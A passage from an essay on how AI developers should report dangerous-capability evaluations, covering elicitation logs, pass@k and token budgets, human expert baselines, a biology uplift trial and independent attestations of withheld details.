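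Most elicitation uses standard methods, such as asking a model to reason before it answers, giving it a programming environment and letting it check its work. Developers' own guides explain how to do these things, so it makes little sense to restrict details of them as tightly as those of a new technique that sharply raised a dangerous score. A developer could publish the names of ordinary methods, but only the general type of an unusual one and its effect on the score.

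STREAM already allows for this, because an independent party can attest to the thoroughness of elicitation when the developer leaves out sensitive details. The Forum suggests in a footnote that developers could publish the effort they spent, for example in hours, and high-level principles such as tool use. But its table lists "High-Level Model Enhancements" in the trusted tier, so a developer could cite the footnote to justify publishing a little or the table to justify publishing nothing.

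Some of the Forum's experts want more openness about claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. This seems reasonable for elicitation, because a set-up that failed to produce dangerous help is less useful to an attacker than one that succeeded. Publishing the set-up could still cause harm, since the same scaffold might work with next year's model. A developer should therefore consider what an unusual technique could do for a more capable model before publishing it.

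*Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulators should make developers state and justify the assumptions behind their safety claims, including the assumption that elicitation was adequate. It concedes that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well, and proposes that regulators halt development when the justification is inadequate. A regulator could read the details in confidence, so the proposal is compatible with the Forum's tiers. The public couldn't check the justification and would have to rely on the regulator's judgement.

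### What hours and general principles leave out

The compromise in the Forum's footnote is easiest to judge with an example. Suppose two developers both run the spinach test and publish the same statement:

> We spent 300 hours improving the set-up. We rewrote the instructions, gave the model tools, added a planning scaffold and fine-tuned the model.

Readers learn from this that the testers did more than try one plain prompt, and they can compare the testers' effort with the effort that attackers in the threat model could make. If the developer spent 900 hours on its previous model, they can ask why it spent so much less on this one. Readers can also learn from the absence of a method. If the statement did not mention tools, they would have reason to think that the score understated what a user with web search could achieve.

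But the same statement could describe two very different histories. Here are the scores after each change, on 100 practice tasks that are not part of the test:

| Set-up | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 10% | 10% |
| Better instructions | 21% | 13% |
| Tools added | 28% | 17% |
| Planning scaffold added | 31% | 22% |
| Fine-tuning added | 31% | 31% |

Developer A's gains shrank until the last change made no difference, while Developer B stopped right after its largest gain, when its gains were still growing. Developer B's model might well have reached the 50% level of concern with more work, but readers could not tell this from the published statement.

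The number of hours spent on elicitation shows how hard the testers worked, which is only loosely related to how well they elicited the model's capabilities. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score by turning on two settings. Testers who spent hundreds of hours rewriting prompts, without noticing that the harness discarded the model's reasoning, could have reported more hours but a much lower score.

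General principles are also too broad to determine how a scaffold should be described. All three of Starace's scaffolds would fit the description "an agent with tools", but the choice among them could change Claude Opus 4.7's score by 14 to 28 points.

In the earlier calculation, a low score supported about 90% confidence that a model lacked a skill after thorough elicitation, but only 61% after a single plain prompt. Reporting the hours spent on elicitation and the principles followed can show that testers went beyond a single prompt. That is much better than reporting nothing, but it doesn't justify the full 90% for an outsider, so it is a poor basis for claiming that the model lacks the skill. To accept that claim, readers also need to know how the score changed as the testers worked.

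### Keeping a log and publishing a summary

Testers who follow the Network's July 2026 guidance will already have this information. The Network treats elicitation as a series of experiments in which evaluators record each change, the reason for it and its effect. They also record the settings they tried and discarded, and explain their final choice.

To stop this process from distorting the final score, the Network recommends dividing the tasks into three separate groups. Evaluators use two to five tasks to experiment by hand and read the model's answers closely. They use another 70% to 80% of the tasks to compare prompts and settings. They keep the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score and do not look at them until they have finished tuning. If they tuned and scored the set-up on the same tasks, they would tend to choose one that happened to suit those tasks, and the score would be too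 high.

The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It makes the model look more capable than it is, so for an inability claim the error is on the side of caution. It is a bigger problem for comparisons between models, especially if the testers tuned the set-up more for one model than for another.

Holding tasks back also makes the final score less precise, because fewer tasks count towards it. If the developer of the spinach test kept only 25 of its 100 tasks for the final score, and the model got about 30% of them right, the 95% interval would run from about 12% to 48%, instead of 21% to 39% with all 100. Anthropic's private test had 33 questions, so the same split would leave only seven to ten for the final score. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a developer with a small test could reasonably depart from them. The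 developer could write separate practice tasks on a harmless subject and keep the whole dangerous test for the final score, though the best set-up for the practice tasks might not be the best one for the test.

The guidance excludes evaluations of AI agents from its scope and refers evaluators elsewhere for advice on designing scaffolding. But the Network says many of the guidance's practices apply to agents too, and recording each change is an obvious example.

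The full log of a dangerous test usually has to stay private, because it contains the prompts and some of the model's answers. The developer can still publish the number of rounds, the type of change in each and the gain it produced. Developer A's summary might read:

> We changed the set-up in five rounds, using 100 practice tasks that are not part of the test. Better instructions raised the score from 10% to 21%, tools raised it to 28%, and a planning scaffold raised it to 31%. Fine-tuning made no difference. We also had two copies of the model debate each answer, but this lowered the score, so we dropped it. On the test itself, the model scored 30%.

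This shows that the gains had run out, at least for these kinds of change. The final 30% is close to the 31% on the practice tasks, so there is no sign that the testers fitted the set-up too closely to those tasks. Including the failed debate saves readers from wondering whether the testers had thought of it. The AI Security Institute similarly has its researchers share negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

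A small gain could be chance, since three points on 100 tasks is only three more right answers. A larger problem is that scores can level off well below what the model can do. With the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from high to extra high added 4.5 points, and raising it to the maximum added only 3.4 more. Testers who varied nothing else might have concluded that the model was approaching its limit, but changing the harness added another 36 points. A log with many rounds of the same type of change is therefore weaker evidence than a shorter one that covers several types.

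The summary is also easier to interpret if the testers change one thing at a time. A sample table in STREAM shows a fictional model scoring 47.3% with its standard set-up and 52.6% with additional scaffolding. The score rises to 63.7% in the last row, where the testers both raised the resource limits and switched from averaging five runs to choosing the best of five. Together these changes added about 11 points, but readers can't tell how much of that came from letting the model work for longer.

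In a dangerous field, the link between a type of change and its gain may be sensitive. If one kind of fine-tuning raised a score from 20% to 60%, a summary that said so would show an attacker where to spend money. The developer could instead list the gains and the changes separately. For example, it might state that four successive changes added 11, 7, 3 and 0 points, and that the changes, in alphabetical order, were fine-tuning, instructions, scaffolding and tools. Readers would still see how widely the testers had searched and that the gains had fallen to zero. An independent body could check which gain belonged to which change.

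## Reporting attempts and budgets

Besides the set-up, readers need to know how many attempts the model had at each task, what limits applied to each attempt, and what ended it. The same test results can look reassuring or alarming depending on these details. Publishing them reveals almost nothing of operational use. Anyone who has used a chatbot knows that they can ask again or let it work for longer, so an attacker gains nothing from learning that a model had five attempts of up to two hours each.

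In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The success rate per attempt was therefore 30%, but an attacker could try more than once.

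### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave a formula for estimating it. Testers make n attempts, count the successes (c) and calculate:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts that all failed. The fraction is therefore the share of groups of k attempts that contain no success. For a benchmark, testers calculate pass@k for each task and average the results.

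Mythos Preview made 10 attempts and succeeded in 3, so n = 10 and c = 3. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures. Pass@5 is therefore 1 − 21/252, or 0.917, which means the model has an estimated 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, even though it failed 7 of the 10 it made.

A common shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5, gives only 0.83. It would be right if the true chance of success were exactly 30%, but Chen and colleagues show that it is too low on average when testers have only an estimate of that chance.

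The formula has limits too, because it assumes independent attempts and an n that is reasonably large compared with k (*Beyond Pass@k*, 2026). Ten attempts are few for estimating pass@5. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. Since only four attempts failed, every group of five drawn from those ten contains a success, and the formula gives a pass@5 of 100%, even though the model could fail five times in a row.

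A real attacker's attempts may not be independent. A failed attempt could alert the target's defenders and make the next one harder, whereas AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The number of attempts also helps readers judge whether the later version is better. If both versions had a 45% chance of success per attempt, their totals would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. But the later version also completed a second simulated attack, which the earlier one never finished, so the improvement is probably real.

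### What a 30% average leaves open

In the spinach test, the model attempted each of the 100 tasks once and scored 30%. Suppose the developer now gives it five attempts at each task, and the average success rate per attempt stays at 30%. The model might have an independent 30% chance of success on every attempt, so that it would solve about 83% of the tasks at least once (1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 0.83). Or it might always solve the same 30 tasks and never the other 70, in which case extra attempts would add nothing.

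| Successes in five attempts | Tasks, if each has a 30% chance | Tasks, if the model always solves 30 and never solves 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 70 |
| 1 | 36 | 0 |
| 2 | 31 | 0 |
| 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 30 |
| Solved at least once | 83 | 30 |

The developer can settle this by publishing the number of tasks that the model solved at least once. A figure near 83 would mean that success on each attempt was largely luck, and a figure near 30 that the model can do some tasks and not others. The full column of counts is better because it also shows mixtures of the two patterns. It doesn't identify any task, so it is as safe to publish as the average.

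McCaslin and colleagues ask for a mean or maximum score, but the mean is 30% in both columns. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, asks evaluators to report how much results vary between runs on each task. It argues that developers can target a fixed set of failures but not unpredictable ones. For a dangerous capability, unpredictable failures are also less reassuring than fixed ones, because an attacker can try again.

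Real results can fall between the two patterns. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard mathematics problems (13%) in each of two runs. It solved only four of the same problems both times, so its pass@2 was 17%.

More attempts can even reverse a ranking. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with two sets of three tasks. The chances of success per attempt are 0.1%, 70% and 90% in the first set, and 5%, 10% and 25% in the second. With one attempt per task, the average scores are 53% and 13%. With 20 attempts, they are about 67% and 84%, because the task with a 0.1% chance in the first set will still almost certainly fail. If these were two models' results on the same test, a report that gave only single-attempt scores would make the second model look safer, even though a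 persistent attacker would succeed more often with it.

### Who picks the right attempt

Pass@k counts a task as solved if any attempt is right, even if nobody could tell which one. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score when an oracle that already knows the tests picks the best attempt. They tested a version of Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, on 164 short programming problems:

| Method | Problems solved |
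|---|---|
| One attempt | 37.7% |
| 100 attempts, choosing the one to which the model gave the highest average probability | 44.5% |
| 100 attempts, choosing one that passes the tests | 77.5% |

Without the tests, the extra 99 attempts raised the score by about 7 percentage points instead of 40. For a real actor without an answer key, the relevant score is the one after the model or the user has picked one answer. A developer that publishes only the any-attempt score may greatly exaggerate what such an actor could achieve.

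Some actors can check their attempts without an answer key, though. An intruder can usually see whether they have got into a network, so the any-attempt score is more realistic for hacking, as long as failed attempts don't expose them. The time each attempt takes also matters. A student with five suggested remedies for a blank strip of filter paper could try all five in an afternoon, but if each trial took a month, the student would need to know which to try first. Developers should therefore choose which score to emphasise based on the threat model, and publishing both is safest for the reader.

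The same problem arises within a single attempt if the model can submit several answers. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, let six models resubmit answers on five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmission added 25.2 percentage points when the testers' software told the models whether each answer was right, but only 9.3 points when they had no feedback.

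Even the 9.3 points reflect lenient scoring, because the models got credit if any of their answers was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most of the benchmarks. On a medical benchmark, models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A small pilot suggested that having an AI model choose among the answers could recover much of the lost score on some benchmarks. A report should therefore state how many answers the model could submit, what feedback it received and which answer counted.

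### Limits on tokens, time and money

Testers often limit the number of tokens (words and word fragments) that a model can read and write in an attempt. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models solved about 8% of a set of hacking tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubled. AISI warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could put it above a threshold for concern.

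*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% from raising the token limit from 10 million to 100 million, which required no technical sophistication from the person running the model. A claim that a model can't do a task, if it is based on a small budget, therefore covers only attackers who would stop at a similar budget.

There is no standard formula readers can use to correct for a small budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that nearly doubling a typical limit added only 0.3 percentage points on a software benchmark, while raising the limit on Humanity's Last Exam from 64,000 to 5 million tokens added about 12. Scores at several limits are therefore the most useful results to publish. AISI's *More compute, more capability* treats a score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the test ends. Mythos Preview was still improving at its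 limit of 100 million tokens, so its 3 successes in 10 may understate what it could do.

A reader can't estimate the result of one long attempt by adding up short ones. No model that AISI tested finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens each would therefore probably all fail, but Mythos Preview had a 30% chance of finishing in a single attempt of 100 million tokens. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading the budget over several attempts worked well for some question-and-answer tests. A report therefore needs to give both the limit per attempt and the number of attempts.

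A low limit can still be a reasonable choice. AISI caps some hacking tests at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, and it states that this understates what they can do. At that limit, the newest models have an 80% chance of completing tasks that take a person about 2 hours, compared with about 14 hours at 50 million tokens. Quoting the 2-hour figure without the limit would seriously understate the risk.

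### Stopping rules

An attempt can end because the model submits an answer, gives up or reaches a limit, or because the software stops it for repeating itself. Readers should know how many failures came from reaching a limit, because a model that ran out of time might have succeeded with more, while one that confidently submitted a wrong answer probably would not have.

Testers also need a rule for when to stop repeating a task. Suppose the spinach model has a 30% chance of success on each attempt at every task, and the testers repeat each task until the model solves it. Out of 100 tasks, about 30 need one attempt and get a success rate of 100%, about 21 need two and get 50%, and so on. These rates average about 52%, well above the true 30%. Dividing total successes by total attempts would give roughly 30%, but readers can do that only if the developer publishes both totals. Testers can avoid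 this overestimate by fixing the number of attempts in advance.

For a version of the spinach test with five attempts per task, all this information might fit into one paragraph:

> The model attempted each task five times, starting fresh each time. An attempt ended when the model submitted an answer, or after 2 million tokens or one hour. We did not tell the model whether its answers were right. It solved 30% of the tasks per attempt on average. It solved 22 tasks every time, solved 16 some of the time and never solved the other 62. When it picked one of its own five answers for each task, it scored 32%. Only 4% of the failed attempts hit the token or time limit.

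Readers can see that allowing five attempts would raise the score to 38% at most, that the model is poor at recognising its best answers, and that a longer time limit would probably make little difference.

### Two results for GPT-6 Astra

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 math problems, posed or studied by Paul Erdős, that were unsolved in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in a form that software can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 in the official run, with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Across all of Epoch AI's attempts, including those with larger budgets and different set-ups, it solved 5.

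| Problem | Successful attempts | Counted in the official score |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | Yes |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | Yes |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | No |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | No |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | No |
| 56 others, with two to five attempts each | 0 of 172 | No |

The official score of 3% is the one to use for comparing models, because all of them were tested under the same rules. The 5 of 68 result is better evidence of what the model can sometimes do, but it isn't a pass@k score for any k, because the number of attempts and the budget varied. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, and the official run cost roughly $20,000.

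The table also shows that the model solved problems 74 and 126 every time, while problems 548 and 571 took some luck or a larger budget. The 172 failures are just as informative. Adamczewski and Bloom complain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that announcements of AI solutions to open problems are usually "a numerator without a denominator", because outsiders don't know how many attempts failed. However, three or so failures don't show that the model can't solve a problem. If it had a 20% chance per attempt, it would fail three times in a row about half the time.

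Problem 1 shows that a budget rule can change a score. Astra's prices were not yet public, so the software charged it at an older model's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and left out problem 1, which the model had solved for $405 in the official run. With a limit of $450, the score would have been 3 of 68. They also disclose that the model was shown a larger remaining budget than it had, and might have worked differently with the correct figure.

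In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), all 66 attempts that didn't count as solutions under the $300 limit had used up that budget, so the official score is a poor guide to what a user with a larger budget could do. *FrontierMath Erdős* also reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a batch of over 700 proofs from OpenAI.

### When the cost of a success is sensitive

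Reporting the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes, can be hazardous. The AI security company Irregular has proposed this measure, and AISI considers it useful for judging whether a hacking task is economically feasible. The figure for the official Erdős run, about $10,000 per solved problem, is harmless and helps mathematicians decide whether to try the same thing.

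Publishing a low cost for a serious crime could persuade someone that the attack is worth trying, even though the figure doesn't explain how to carry it out. This is an attention hazard. The developer could instead state whether the cost fell within the budget in its threat model, and give the exact figure to an independent body. As with other details that depend on the result, the developer should decide how to report the cost before the test.

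Readers may still be able to work out the cost per success. If a report gives a 30% success rate and an average cost of $60 per attempt, the cost per success is $200. A developer that wants to hide this figure has to withhold the average cost too. It can usually still publish the token limit, which shows only the most an attempt could have cost. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average attempt cost around $10 and the most expensive nearly $60.

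## Describing the experts and the human baseline

The number of attempts and the time limit matter for people as well as for models. If a model has two hours and web access for each task, readers can learn little about which is better by comparing it with people who had ten minutes and no books. Readers therefore need to know who took part in a test and under what conditions.

Readers also need to know who did what. "Experts designed and validated the test" could mean that separate groups wrote the tasks, checked the answers and took the test, or that the same five people did all three. People who take a test they wrote will score close to 100%, which makes almost any model look weak.

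### What to publish about each role

| Role | Usually safe to publish | Leave out or make less precise |
|---|---|---|
| Task writers | Number, fields, type of employer, ties to the developer | A speciality so narrow that it reveals the threat |
| Answer checkers | Number, fields, independence from the writers, questions removed | The content of disputed questions |
| Graders | Number, qualifications, recruitment, training, payment | Details that identify a person |
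| Red-teamers | Number, broad fields, hours, experience with the model | Names, and the lines of questioning that worked |
| Baseline group | Number, fields, experience, recruitment, time, materials, payment, scores | Rare combinations of details, exact posts held |
| Uplift study participants | Eligibility rules, background, recruitment, payment, AI training, dropouts | Names and individual chat logs |

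A few sentences are usually enough to describe each role. In sample texts by McCaslin and colleagues, two experts with microbiology PhDs write the rubric, and two others independently check the questions and rubric. The developer discards the five questions on which the checkers disagree. Another sample text describes five graders who also have microbiology PhDs. The developer finds them through a contractor's expert network, trains them for two hours and pays them. They have no continuing conflicts of interest.

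Wintermute and colleagues give less detail about their biosecurity benchmark. They state that 14 subject-matter experts wrote the 107 tasks, which then went through internal peer review. This description omits the experts' qualifications. Internal review is also weaker evidence than outside review, since colleagues may share blind spots.

### Protecting the people involved

Someone who has worked on biological threats could attract unwelcome attention from people who want that knowledge. STREAM lets developers omit details that would probably identify a grader, and the same protection makes sense for people in every other role.

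Removing names may not keep experts anonymous, because specialist fields are small. One of STREAM's sample texts describes a baseline group of 15 experts, of whom two are virologists, two work outside the United States, and five have government or military experience of assessing biological threats. The longest career is 28 years. Each fact is harmless alone, but if one virologist also had the 28-year career and worked abroad, a colleague could probably guess who it was from a table that combined these details. The sample text avoids this by giving separate totals. A developer could make it safer still by replacing the longest career with a band, such as "six had over 15 years' experience", and readers would lose almost no useful information.

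A description of someone's experience can also give away what a test is about. If the Parmesan report listed the inventor of a particular ageing method among its question writers, forgers would know to look into that method. Readers could judge the quality of the questions almost as well from "a professional cheesemaker with 20 years' experience". Similarly, a biology report can state that some experts had worked in biodefence without naming the programme or the organisms they studied.

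### Why "expert" says little by itself

The same people can score differently depending on the questions. In another STREAM sample text, the 15 experts average 62%, but the microbiologists average 71.2% on one topic within their speciality and 58.3% on a topic outside it. A model that scored 65% would be above or below "expert level" depending on the questions asked. Some developers also mark people only on questions in their own field, or give them a shorter test than they give the model. STREAM requires developers to disclose such differences.

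Time and reference materials matter too. The fictional experts had eight hours for the whole test and could use the internet and some modelling software, but not AI. They spent an average of 7.5 minutes per question and up to 25 minutes on the hardest. They earned $200 an hour, with a bonus of $50 to $200 for high scores. Even the largest bonus was only an eighth of the $1,600 they could earn in eight hours, so it may not have changed their effort much. The developer therefore also asked them to rate their effort, and 14 of the 15 gave at least 8 out of 10.

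McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who lack time, tools or motivation will set an artificially low baseline, which makes the model seem more dangerous than it is. A baseline can also be too high. If a developer recruited only the best specialists in the world and used their score as its threshold for concern, a model could outperform most working scientists and still count as "below expert level". Readers should check that the baseline is not unrealistically strong when a developer claims that its model lacks a capability, and that it is not too weak when a developer claims that its model beats experts.

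The number of experts tested also matters. The 15 fictional experts' average has a 95% interval of about 52% to 72%. If only five experts had taken the spinach test, with a similar spread of scores, their 50% average would have an interval of about 27% to 73%, which includes the model's 30%. The level of concern would still be 50%, but the developer would have little basis for calling it the experts' level.

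### If the experts' 50% came from a short closed-book test

Suppose the experts in the spinach example had one minute per task and no books or internet, while the model could search the web. Suppose also that they would average 80% with a full day and their usual reference books.

| How the experts scored 50% | What the model's 30% means | What a later model's 55% would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A full day, with books and the web | It is well below experts at work | It is about as good as experts at work |
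| One minute per task, closed book | It is even further below experts at work | It beats experts' quick recall but not their normal work |

The claim that the model is worse than experts becomes stronger, because the model's 30% is much further from 80% than from 50%. But the 50% level of concern is no longer justified. The developer chose it because it was the experts' score, and that score reflects only what experts can remember in a hurry. If a later model scored 55%, the developer might announce that it had overtaken the experts, even though they would still do far better in a real laboratory.

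Raising the level of concern to 80% could be a mistake, though. A beginner with a web browser might solve only 15% of the tasks, so a model that solved 55% could help that person a great deal without matching an expert. A level of 50% may still be sensible, but the developer would have to justify it by comparison with beginners. Readers can't tell that the original justification has failed unless they know the test conditions.

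A safe description of the original, fairer baseline might read:

> Twelve laboratory teachers took the test. All had at least five years' experience running experiments of this kind, and none had written tasks for us or worked for us before. We recruited them through a teachers' association and paid them $60 an hour, plus $100 for a score above 60%. They had eight hours and could use books and the web, but not AI. On average, they took six hours and scored 50% (95% interval: 39% to 61%).

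### When there is no human baseline

Sometimes a developer has a good reason not to test people. In one STREAM sample text, export controls on the subject would have limited recruitment to "US persons" and required an approval process of 6 to 12 months. Human scores may also be uninformative if earlier models already far exceed them.

STREAM then requires another point of comparison. In one example, a panel of eight biosecurity experts agrees over three rounds of discussion that scores of 45% to 65% would be moderately concerning and higher scores highly concerning. A developer whose model is not among the most capable can compare it with a stronger one. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with other models can have a ratchet effect, in which each new model looks only slightly better than the last while the absolute level of capability becomes worrying.

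### Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores

Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's results on six chemical and biological tests with those of other Gemini models. It gave no human scores, so readers could see that Gemini 2.5 Pro was somewhat better than its predecessors, but not whether any of the models was good enough to worry about.

Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from three published papers for comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro exceeded the experts on three tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. A score clearly below the experts' can be a reason to rule out a dangerous capability, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had no such score on these six tests.

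One comparison was unfair to the experts. Their score on the Virology Capabilities Test came from the harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer, while the model only had to pick one. The general conclusion holds without this test, because the model was not clearly worse than experts on the five others. But the baselines for those five tests came from different groups of people, so readers would need to check the conditions for each.

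Google had little reason to omit the human scores, since they were already public and could not have helped an attacker. Even the cautious Frontier Model Forum asks for them and considers them unlikely to increase the risk. The OpenAI and Anthropic reports in the same comparison gave the human scores but, unlike Google's report, did not give labelled confidence intervals for the virology test.

### An uplift study published in detail

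Matching experts on a written test does not show that a model can make a beginner competent in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial to test this directly. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked on five laboratory tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried out the whole process.

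Researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including the Gemini 2.5 series. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that AI made no difference, because so few people succeeded. Before the trial, the researchers expected completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, or about 14 and 31 people. Specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. The researchers calculated that, at the low completion rate they found, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

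Other results suggest some benefit. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more of its members reached the step. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices would succeed without AI, the estimate implies about 28% with it, and the interval implies a range of 15% to 52%.

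The trial also covers only mid-2025 models, used by people who were often not very skilled with them. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do, and this warning is even more important now that much stronger models are available.

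### What Hong and colleagues disclosed

STREAM scores only benchmarks, but an appendix gives provisional advice on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. Hong and colleagues published most of what it recommends:

| What readers need to know | What Hong and colleagues disclosed |
|---|---|
| Who counts as a novice | Adults with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of certain laboratory techniques |
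| Recruitment | Advertisements at Boston-area universities, on social media and recruitment platforms, and at community events |
| AI training | Four hours for both groups, before random assignment |
| Models and safeguards | Model families and developers; safety classifiers off |
| Cheating | AI sites and messaging apps blocked for the internet group; 4 of its 76 members admitted occasional AI use |
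| Statistical power | Chances of detecting effects of different sizes |

These details show that "novice" can be as vague as "expert". Half the participants came from biological science fields, and most were undergraduates. They may have known more biology than the attackers in some threat models and less than those in others. STREAM's appendix warns of similar problems when developers recruit their own employees, who may be more technically skilled than many attackers, or people with security clearances, who may already know the subject.

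Training both groups was a sensible precaution. If only the AI group had received training, and the lessons had included some biology, the researchers could have mistaken the effect of the lessons for the effect of the models. Blocking AI for the other group was necessary because many search engines now include it.

Hong and colleagues also disclosed changes that could have looked suspicious if readers had found them later. After the trial, they lowered one task's success threshold to a fifth of the original because participants had received too little material to reach it. They did this before learning which group each participant was in, so they could not have chosen the threshold to favour either group. They also published their registered plans and analysis code.

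The paper mentions hourly pay and a completion bonus for participants but gives no amounts, so readers can't judge how strongly money motivated them. It says that "safety classifiers", which are filters, were off, but this doesn't establish whether the models had also been trained to refuse dangerous requests. The data and code availability statements don't offer the participants' chat logs. Withholding those seems right, since they could reveal which requests produced useful laboratory advice, and the paper still summarises how often people used the models.

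The paper names its advisers but not its participants, who had code names such as "Wise Wolf". Its tables of personal background include a few categories with only one person. The tables don't link those people to their results, but merging the smallest categories would have protected their anonymity better.

Hong and colleagues declare no competing interests, but they disclose that the Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial, and they thank staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, among other companies, for help with its design and operation. The funders had no authority over the design. Developers and researchers should describe such ties specifically, because readers who saw only the declaration would not know that the industry had been involved. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, also worked on STREAM and on the review of Google's report, which probably helps explain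 why the paper follows STREAM's advice closely.

### The Forum's advice on uplift studies

The Forum helped pay for this trial despite its advice against publishing the in-depth methods of uplift studies. One of its representatives also sat on the advisory board that assessed the risks of publishing the paper and authorised publication. This does not necessarily mean that the Forum has changed its mind about uplift studies in general, but the trial shows that at least some of them can be described publicly in considerable detail.

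The harmless design made this easier. Participants received goals rather than instructions, so the researchers could describe the tasks without publishing a procedure. In a study where participants wrote plans for an attack, both the task and the best answers would be dangerous, and the Forum's caution would be much more justified. Details of where AI helped most would also have been more sensitive if the uplift had been large.

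Neither reason justifies hiding how researchers recruited people, assigned them to groups, trained them or analysed the results. The Forum's public tier would have included the participants' backgrounds, the completion rates and a warning about low statistical power. But a strict reading would have kept the detailed analysis, including participants' progress through the 22 steps, in the trusted tier. Readers might well then have concluded from the completion rates, 5.2% against 6.6%, that AI gave novices no help.

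## Independent confirmation of withheld details

Some details, such as a rubric that describes hazardous steps or the name of a tool that raised a model's score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, have to stay private however carefully a developer words its report. Readers can't check these details, but an independent party can examine them and publish an attestation, which is a statement that it has seen the details and a description of what it found.

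STREAM accepts an attestation in place of a sensitive detail if the model report confirms that the developer gave that specific detail to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute. McCaslin and colleagues flag criteria where this is likely to come up, but developers can use an attestation for any detail they reasonably believe should not be public.

The attestation distinguishes this from sharing details within a trusted network, where the public doesn't learn what the recipients thought of them. But under the general rule, the attestation only has to be "relevant to this information", so its value depends heavily on what the independent party writes.

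### From handover to publication

Suppose the developer of the spinach test publishes the gains from its four changes to the set-up (11, 7, 3 and 0 points) but tells only a reviewer which change produced which gain, by sharing the full log of this work. The log is the developer's own account, so to check it the reviewer also needs the model's raw answers and access to the version of the model that the developer tested.

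The reviewer can then check that the public summary matches the log and that the log matches the raw answers. These checks show that the developer was honest, but not that the elicitation was good. To judge the elicitation, the reviewer has to look for things the testers never tried, and preferably rerun some tasks with its own changes. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly at video games because the harness discarded the model's reasoning. A reviewer who only compared documents would have confirmed that the account was accurate, even though the set-up was bad.

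Before publication, the developer usually checks the reviewer's draft for confidential information. STREAM recommends including the final statement in the model report. It helps if the reviewer also publishes the statement separately, because the developer could otherwise quote only the favorable parts.

### A weak and a strong attestation

A weak attestation for the spinach test might read:

> An independent organisation reviewed our elicitation methods and found them thorough.

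Readers don't know who the reviewer was, what it saw, or what it would have counted as inadequate. A stronger version, with invented details, might read:

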